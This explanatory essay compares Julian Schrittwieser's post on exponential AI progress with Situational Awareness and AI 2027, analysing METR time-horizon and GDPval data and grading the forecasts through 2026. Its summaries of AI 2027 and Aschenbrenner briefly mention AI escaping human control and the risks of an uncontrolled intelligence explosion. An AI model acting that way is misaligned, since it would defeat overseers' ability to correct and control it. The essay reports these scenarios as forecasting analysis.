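# Julian Schrittwieser's "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" compared with AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

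## What does Schrittwieser argue, and what do his two measurements show?

"Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" is a short post by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published on his personal blog on 27 September 2025. He argues that public commentators underrate AI because they judge it by the mistakes of present systems and ignore trends that researchers have measured. Two longer works also forecast very capable AI within a few years: *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors. All three rely on trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by assuming that a measured trend will continue at its past rate. Schrittwieser relies mainly on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *AI 2027* uses those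 measurements in a supporting forecast, and Aschenbrenner wrote before they existed.

Schrittwieser spent ten years at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, and MuZero, which mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being programmed with the rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020, *MuZero*). He joined Anthropic in October 2024. He explained on X that he wrote "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" because, as a researcher at a leading AI company, he was often surprised by how little people discussing AI in public knew about current progress.

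### The argument

The post begins with the early weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists still treated a pandemic as a remote possibility. Schrittwieser writes that its timing and scale were already "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends" (quoted in PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*). The analogy is about how people respond to growth and doesn't explain why AI should grow. Epidemiologists knew why infections multiplied, but Schrittwieser offers only the record of past improvement for AI.

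Schrittwieser sees two mistakes in commentary on AI progress. Some people notice that models still make errors when they write programs or design websites, and conclude that AI will never do such work at a human level or will have only a minor effect. Schrittwieser replies that a few years earlier, a machine doing these things at all was science fiction. Others chat with two successive models, notice little difference, and conclude that progress has stalled. Arithmetic supports him on this second point. If an ability doubles every seven months, two models released two months apart differ by about 22%, and an ordinary conversation doesn't include the long tasks where that difference would show.

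### METR's time horizon

His first measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about one second to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled contractors on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, they estimated the length instead.

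AI agents (models equipped with tools and a program that lets them act step by step) then made about eight attempts at each task. Kwa and colleagues scored every attempt as a success or a failure and, for each agent, fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. For the models in the study, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

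The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The points lie close to a straight line, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The slope implies that the horizon doubles every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour horizon expresses the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unattended, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model completes every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours,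 it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's human times come from contractors who started each task without background, as a new hire would. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so an eight-hour task in the suite may take an hour for someone who knows the project. The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with full instructions and an automatic score, and agents did worse on the messier ones. In a note on the measure's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR (2026) adds that a horizon of X hours does not mean AI can be given any task shorter than X, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

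Schrittwieser's own contribution is to check whether newer models kept pace with METR's trend. METR's first graph ended with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. That model was seven months old when he wrote, exactly one doubling time, so he looked at METR's updated graph. It showed GPT-5 above two hours, slightly ahead of the trend line.

This test is fair but small. In the task suite METR used in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood at 56 minutes and GPT-5 at 138, a ratio of 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. In an update of its estimates, METR (2026) lists overlapping 95% intervals of 28 to 94 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68 to 281 for GPT-5. The two models were released about five and a half months apart. GPT-5 should have reached about 96 minutes if the trend had kept doubling every seven months, as METR estimated, and about 73 if it had slowed to doubling every fourteen. Both values lie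 inside GPT-5's interval. The evidence is somewhat stronger than the wide intervals imply, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all models together, and because o3 (94 minutes) and Grok 4 (109) fall in order between the two. Still, the test covers only about one doubling of a trend that had already run for six years. It is evidence against a sudden halt in 2025, but it cannot do much to distinguish a steady pace from a slower or faster one.

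### GDPval

Progress on coding tasks might not carry over to the rest of the economy, because engineers at AI companies know software better than any other work. Schrittwieser raises this objection himself and answers it with GDPval, a test that OpenAI had released two days before his post. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work, including lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a legal brief, a care plan or a slide deck.

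Experts from the same occupation compare the human product with the model's product, both unlabeled, and judge which is better or whether they are equally good. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The blinding is imperfect because Grok's output occasionally included its name. Two human graders agree only 71% of the time.

The scores that Schrittwieser saw come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Claude Opus 4.1, made by his own employer, did best: graders rated 47.6% of its products as good as the expert's or better. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes this as just under half. For OpenAI's models, Patwardhan and colleagues list win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. (Their definition of that rate does not mention ties, so it may not match the Opus figure exactly.)

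Schrittwieser concedes that the OpenAI series seems to flatten towards GPT-5. He attributes this to OpenAI having aimed GPT-5 at consumers, which is a guess, and points out that Opus 4.1 is already ahead of the line. Patwardhan and colleagues explain part of the gap between the two models more concretely. They found that Opus 4.1 excelled in layout and document formatting, while GPT-5 was more accurate and lost mainly because of formatting errors. An improved prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files raised its win rate by five percentage points.

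A greater problem is that Schrittwieser writes of exponential improvement across many industries, while both the GDPval paper and OpenAI's announcement describe the progress as linear. GDPval's scores are also percentages, which can't exceed 100 and so are poorly suited to detecting exponential growth. GDPval does show models coming close to experts in work far from software. But METR's follow-up work would have been better evidence of exponential improvement outside software. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. Horizons for visual computer use, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

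GDPval also leaves out much of what makes a job hard. Each task is fully specified, and the model gets one attempt, with no client to question or colleague to persuade. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that the model had to work out the context, GPT-5 did worse. When experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common rating was acceptable but weaker, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

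Schrittwieser expects 2026 to be a pivotal year for bringing AI into the economy, so it matters how much time models save experts. An expert needs 404 minutes on average for a task in the subset, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the expert tries GPT-5 once and does the task personally if the result falls short. The expected time is about 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 0.61 × 404 for redoing the work, or 360 minutes in all, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With a win rate of 50%, it would be 1.28 times as fast. Near-parity with experts saves only a modest amount of time this way, because the expert still has to review every attempt and redo half the tasks, which takes 202 minutes per task when averaged over all of them.

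### The three predictions

Schrittwieser closes with three dated predictions, which he calls a relatively conservative extrapolation:

- By mid-2026, models will be able to work autonomously for full days of eight working hours.
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

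The first forecast treats METR's task length as a length of working time, a reading METR warns against. In METR's terms, it is a forecast of an eight-hour time horizon by mid-2026. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, so reaching 480 minutes requires log₂(480/137) = 1.81 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 12.7 months, until late August 2026. To reach eight hours by mid-2026, a little under eleven months after GPT-5, the horizon has to double about every six months.

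A six-month doubling time is faster than METR's central estimate of seven months, though within its confidence interval. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the original study, noted that recent trends might predict the future better than those before 2024. Fitting the trend to only the 2024 and 2025 models moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. "Conservative" is therefore accurate relative to that steeper trend, but slightly generous relative to the seven-month one.

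The projected date for an eight-hour horizon is sensitive to both the doubling time and GPT-5's measured horizon. In its January 2026 update, METR put the doubling time on the old task suite at 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024, figures that Schrittwieser did not have. It also revised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, using a larger suite. The table shows how each change shifts the date, counting from GPT-5's release.

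| Starting point for GPT-5 | Doubling time | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 137 minutes | 7 months | late August 2026 |
| 137 minutes | 165 days | early June 2026 |
| 137 minutes | 109 days | February 2026 |
| 68 minutes (low end of interval) | 7 months | late March 2027 |
| 281 minutes (high end of interval) | 7 months | January 2026 |
| 214 minutes (later estimate) | 7 months | April 2026 |
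| 23–34 minutes (80% success, at the usual 4–6 times shorter) | 7 months | late October 2027 to about the end of February 2028 |

The last row matters most for interpreting the prediction, because Schrittwieser names no success rate. An employer who heard that a model could work alone for a full day would probably expect it to succeed more than half the time, and at an 80% success rate the same trend reaches that length more than a year after his date. The evidence was also thinnest for tasks this long. Only 14 of the 170 tasks METR used in 2025 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on six of those.

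The second prediction depends much less on the trend continuing. The win rate rose by 26.5 points in the roughly fifteen months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and Opus 4.1 was only 2.4 points short of 50%. That threshold is a little lenient because the score counts ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts, winning as often as it lost, would score above 50%. The harder part of the prediction is "across many industries". In government, retail and wholesale trade the strongest models were already close to the experts in 2025, but in some other sectors every model had a low win rate.

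It is hard to say what would count as failure for the third prediction, because Schrittwieser gives no figure for "frequently" or "many", and graders already preferred a model's work to an expert's in a good share of comparisons in 2025. He adds that drawing straight lines on graphs is likely to beat most experts' judgement. For a more concrete picture of the years ahead, he recommends Epoch AI's report on 2030 and, in particular, *AI 2027*.

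## How do Situational Awareness and AI 2027 reach their dates, and how do their claims differ from his?

Schrittwieser extrapolates a measure of what models can do. Aschenbrenner, writing fifteen months earlier, had no such measure and extrapolated the computing power and better algorithms that developers put into the models. AI 2027 draws on both kinds of evidence and adds a good deal of judgement.

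### Situational Awareness

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling algorithmic efficiency counts the same as doubling the hardware. He counts this progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a tenfold increase.

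The computing power used to train leading models had roughly tripled every year for a decade and a half, or grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, mainly because of higher spending. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic progress adds another 0.5 OOMs a year. His best evidence is image recognition, where the computation needed for a given accuracy fell at about that rate from 2012 to 2021. The research group Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

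Over the four years he counts from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, these rates give

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 OOMs,

or a 10,000-fold increase. His own best guess is about 5 OOMs, or 100,000-fold, within a range of 3 to 6. He thinks 2 more OOMs of computing power very likely by the end of 2027 and 3 plausible, the latter with a training cluster costing over $100 billion. With 2 OOMs from algorithms, a total of 5 therefore requires the more expensive cluster. (The calendar helps him a little: GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the end of 2027 is 4.75 years later, and 1 OOM a year gives 4.75.) The difference matters because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took an estimated 4.5 to 6 OOMs. Five more would repeat it, while four would fall short.

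Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expects another improvement of that size to produce models that outperform people with PhDs. This is the least rigorous step in his argument. Test scores rise predictably with effective compute, but that doesn't establish that five more orders of magnitude will take models from passing school exams to doing original research. He admits that the comparison with children is "highly imperfect".

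He also expects large gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing the handicaps that keep a capable model from being useful, so that a chatbot becomes an agent with tools. For instance, letting a model reason step by step can improve its results on mathematics problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in computing power. On a set of METR's agent tasks, GPT-4 scored 5% in its raw form, 20% with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later training and better tools. Aschenbrenner leaves such gains out of his 5 OOMs because they are hard to put on the same scale, though he thinks they are roughly as large as the gains from hardware or algorithms.

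In 2024, models still lacked background knowledge of their employer, could not use a computer as a person does, and could not think about a problem for long. Aschenbrenner measures thinking in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently amount to a few minutes of thought, and millions of tokens amount to months. By 2027 he expects a "drop-in remote worker" that can work independently on a project for weeks. This is the closest forecast in the series to a time horizon, but it concerns how long the AI works, which METR's measure does not.

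In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner doesn't assume that the trends will last. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while one filtered collection of public web text held only about 30 trillion. If developers find no way to learn more from limited data, he sees "a very real chance things stall out". Spending also can't keep multiplying once a cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars or more. He therefore expects effective compute to grow much more slowly after the early 2030s, and thinks AGI may be a long way off if it hasn't arrived by then.

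If AGI arrives, he expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI. He estimates that the tens of millions of AI chips available by 2027 could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. At 6,000 tokens an hour per person, that equals the thinking of well over 100 million people. He reserves half the chips for experiments and settles on about 100 million automated researchers. If they made algorithms improve ten times as fast, a decade of progress at 0.5 OOMs a year would take one year. Those 5 OOMs would match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could follow AGI within about a year.

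The tenfold speed-up is Aschenbrenner's judgement. He concedes that researchers need to run experiments, and that the computing power for experiments wouldn't grow as fast as the number of automated researchers. He considers ten times conservative because research effort would rise about a millionfold. The past trends don't show how much of that effort a chip shortage would waste, because humans did the research in all the years those trends cover.

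Much of the series is about the political consequences. Aschenbrenner thinks that reliably controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, which a rapid intelligence explosion could turn into a catastrophe. He wants American laboratories to guard their secrets from China, and expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he expects the US government to nationalise the research to prevent theft and to stop private companies from becoming the most powerful in the world. On this view, much of the work on regulating AI companies is irrelevant.

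### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the coming years through a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. An accompanying paper, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a company will first have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The exact definition requires that 5% of the company's computing power be enough to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each completing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

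One of AI 2027's two methods extrapolates the trend in time horizons. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumes that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. That figure is a compromise between the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months suggested by the few models released since 2024.

The two forecasters disagreed widely about how long a time horizon an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of working time, while Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on a company's real work, but he required far more on METR's tasks because they are tidier than real projects and METR timed them with people less expert than a company's best engineers.

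They also had to judge whether growth would be exponential, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last in their model. Lifland gave each a 45% chance, Jurkovic gave exponential growth 50% and superexponential growth 40%, and both left 10% for growth that slows down. They argue for superexponential growth partly from the faster pace since 2024 and partly from an analogy with people, for whom going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They note that the analogy may not carry over to AI.

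If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The total can never exceed 45 months, however long the required horizon, and critics later attacked this property. Jurkovic's required horizon of 1.5 months, or 250 working hours, is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's horizon of 10 years, or 20,000 working hours, is about 16 doublings. Counting from March 2025 gives the following central estimates for each.

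| Horizon required at 80% success | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (Jurkovic) | late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland) | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |

The steeper curve brings Lifland's date forward by three years. It also makes the disagreement about the required horizon matter much less, because an eightyfold longer horizon adds more than two years under exponential growth but less than eight months under superexponential growth. These calculations omit a few months for making the AI faster and cheaper, and any help that AI gives to AI research. The full simulation includes both, along with the uncertainty in each estimate, and gave Lifland a median of August 2027. That is earlier than either date in his row, so the assumed help from AI must have brought the date forward a good deal.

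Lifland put more weight on the other method, called benchmarks and gaps. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR gave people up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to past scores and found that AI would reach roughly the level of the best human some time in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, each gap would take to close. Lifland's central estimates were:

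- 18 months to reach a longer time horizon
- 3 to handle large codebases
- 6 to work without ready-made feedback
- 1.4 to manage several connected projects
- 1.7 to learn a company's specialised work
- 6.9 to become fast and cheap enough
- 5.5 for anything overlooked

These add up to 42.5 months. Jurkovic's add up to 32.6, and those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch add up to 74.6. The forecasters disagreed most about feedback. RE-Bench lets agents check their score at any time, and they did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Real research seldom provides such a score. The FutureSearch forecasters allowed 18.3 months for agents to learn to work without one, while Jurkovic allowed three.

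The model runs through these months faster than the 2024 pace because algorithmic progress speeds up along the way, until the superhuman coder makes it 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's central estimate and 8.5 times in Lifland's. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that a bug had exaggerated the speed-up before that point, which changed the model's median by about nine months.

After allowing for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, Lifland put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030 at the time of publication, Jurkovic at 2028 and FutureSearch at 2033. The scenario nevertheless has the coder arrive in 2027, because Kokotajlo and colleagues considered that the single most likely year. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027,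 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over many later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2029. Lifland's forecast had a very long tail, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050.

The scenario also relies less on METR's graph than many readers assumed. METR published the graph about two weeks before AI 2027 came out, when the scenario was nearly finished. Kokotajlo and colleagues had rewritten the scenario from scratch once, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, was corrected after some of the AI 2027 authors pointed out that the scenario's predictions do not rest mainly on METR's report. The supporting forecast relies more on METR. Even in the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the largest gap for both Lifland and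 Jurkovic is the time horizon, which they calculated from METR's trend.

A superhuman coder can carry out experiments without being especially good at choosing them. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first one would have at least the research judgement of a middling researcher at a leading company. Its speed would hasten the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best human AI researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Those systems would then design their successors, and the scenario reaches superintelligence within about a year of the first superhuman coder. In the scenario's two endings, the leading American company either keeps racing China and loses control of its AI, or slows down and keeps control.

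### Comparing the three

| | Schrittwieser | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Time horizon and GDPval | Growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, plus unhobbling | Trends, tabletop exercises and expert comments; time horizon and RE-Bench in the supporting forecast |
| Curve | Exponential | Exponential until AGI, then much faster; slower from the early 2030s if AGI has not arrived | Exponential or superexponential, with a further boost from AI research |
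| Endpoint | Models that frequently outperform experts by the end of 2027 | AGI by 2027, superintelligence about a year later | Superhuman coder in 2027, superintelligence within about a year |
| AI-driven research | Not discussed in the post | Fits a decade of algorithmic progress into a year once AGI exists | Speeds progress before the superhuman coder and far more afterwards |
| Alignment | Not discussed | Unsolved but solvable, and dangerous in a rapid explosion | AI escapes control in one ending |
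| Geopolitics and policy | Not discussed | US must stay ahead of China; government project by 2027 or 2028 | Race between the US and China; no policy recommended |

All three assume that past trends will continue, and their trends are connected. Longer time horizons come from models trained with more computing power and better algorithms, so METR's curve would probably flatten if the growth Aschenbrenner counts slowed. Schrittwieser's graph is therefore not fully independent support for Aschenbrenner's forecast.

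They also assume that better test results mean better performance at real work. Lifland and Jurkovic allow for the gap between the two most carefully, and more than half of Lifland's 42.5 months are for things other than a longer horizon. Aschenbrenner expects unhobbling to close most of the gap, and Schrittwieser relies on GDPval, whose tasks come with full instructions.

None of these forecasters expects a barrier to stop progress in the next few years. Aschenbrenner discusses the shortage of data at length but bets that developers will overcome it. Lifland and Jurkovic exclude wars and other catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns and serious supply disruptions from their forecast, but assume that growth in computing power will halve from 2029. Schrittwieser relies on the record of progress so far.

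Situational Awareness and AI 2027 differ most from Schrittwieser's post over AI that improves AI. Without that speedup, METR's trend of doubling every seven months goes from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 to about 40 hours by the end of 2027, or 7 to 10 hours at 80% success. Jurkovic's superhuman coder needs 250 hours at 80%, which is about five more doublings and would take until late 2030 or early 2031. Someone can therefore accept everything in Schrittwieser's post and still expect no superhuman coder in 2027.

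Schrittwieser gave a faster rate in an October 2025 interview on the MAD Podcast. According to Global Advisors' *Quote*, a consultancy's page about the interview, he said that the length of task a model can do on its own doubles "every three to four months". He added that people at the leading laboratories saw no slowdown. At 3.5 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would be roughly 110 to 170 hours by the end of 2027, within about one doubling of Jurkovic's threshold. This steady exponential growth could bring his forecast close to AI 2027's coder without an intelligence explosion, but it gives no reason to expect superintelligence a year later.

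The two works he recommends for a fuller picture disagree on the same point. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report by David Owen that Google DeepMind commissioned, also extrapolates current trends, including scores on RE-Bench. It expects the growth in computing power to continue until 2030, when a leading training cluster would cost over $100 billion. By then AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language and help mathematicians complete formal proofs.

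Epoch AI sees "no particular reason" to expect algorithmic progress to accelerate, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic expect a superhuman coder to make it several times faster. Epoch AI predicts that AI assistants will eventually make scientists 10–20% more productive at the tasks the assistants help with. It also expects practical effects to lag behind what the models can do. For example, it expects few if any drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited even from the AI tools of 2025, because laboratory work and clinical trials take years.

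## How have the predictions fared so far?

Schrittwieser predicted that by mid-2026 models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day. Measured by METR's time horizon, they reached eight hours at a 50% success rate months early, but had not reached it at an 80% success rate by the deadline.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone doesn't rule out a true horizon below eight hours. But Opus 4.6 also did well on the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of more than 16 hours. When METR added that model to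 the graph in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

The horizon at 80% success had reached only three hours by April 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That was still about seven times the 25 minutes GPT-5 had managed in August 2025, as noted on LessWrong by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, although METR changed its task suite in between. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the latest rate reported for METR's data, it would reach eight hours in about September, within three months of Schrittwieser's deadline. Todd expected slower growth, to about six hours by the end of the year.

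These 80% figures come from a fitted curve, and METR has few long tasks to fit it to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post criticizing METR's task suite, notes that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of tasks lasting 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes therefore adds almost no information. The post calls for more tasks lasting 16 hours to five days.

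In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. It also chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, which is much harder than doing a day's work.

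Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. On GDPval, the test he relied on, a model did this within three months of his post. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of comparisons. It lost the other 29.1%, so it won more often than it lost as long as ties made up less than 41.8% of all comparisons.

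Results from ordinary work are less favourable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, her employer. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. One research group can't represent many industries, but its tasks are closer to a job than GDPval's self-contained assignments. On present evidence, Schrittwieser was right about assignments like GDPval's, but the claim that models match experts at whole jobs remains unsupported.

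Schrittwieser's last prediction, that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027, remains open, but results in mathematics already fit it. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

### METR's new measurements

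METR measured Opus 4.6 with Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its test introduced in January 2026. METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had timed people on only five of those 31. The 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the new suite (95% interval 107 to 161 days), compared with every 165 days on the old one.

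Some of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. The revision cut the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still about 196 days, using the old estimates for the earliest models.

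METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be roughly 7 to 10 hours, since the 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long. This agrees with the estimate that AI reached eight hours at 80% in about September.

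Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

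A plausible cause of this unevenness is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's steep curve is therefore good evidence about software but weaker evidence for Schrittwieser's forecasts about other industries.

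### AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 contains enough dated numbers to be graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on how they combine the results, since averaging the individual predictions instead of grouping them by category first had already given 75% in February.

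| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

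The graph published with AI 2027 mistakenly showed time horizons growing faster than the underlying model did. The horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's thread called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the superexponential forecast, because the graph reached four hours by the end of that year. AI did fall short of four hours, but that figure came from the mistaken graph.

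Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that most of the scenario's descriptions had held up. For example, coding agents had become more autonomous, and assistants for personal errands had struggled to attract users. But they thought AI was speeding up research less than the scenario described, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was already helping in early 2025.

In AI 2027, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence runs from January to December 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

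### The authors' changing dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, first moved their forecasts later. By the end of 2025, Lifland's median had moved from 2030 to early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. In a new model released that December, they lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. They had also replaced the superhuman coder with a similar milestone, the automated coder. A company that had an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

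| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mostly from METR's data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted Time Horizon 1.1 and added Opus 4.6 and other new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

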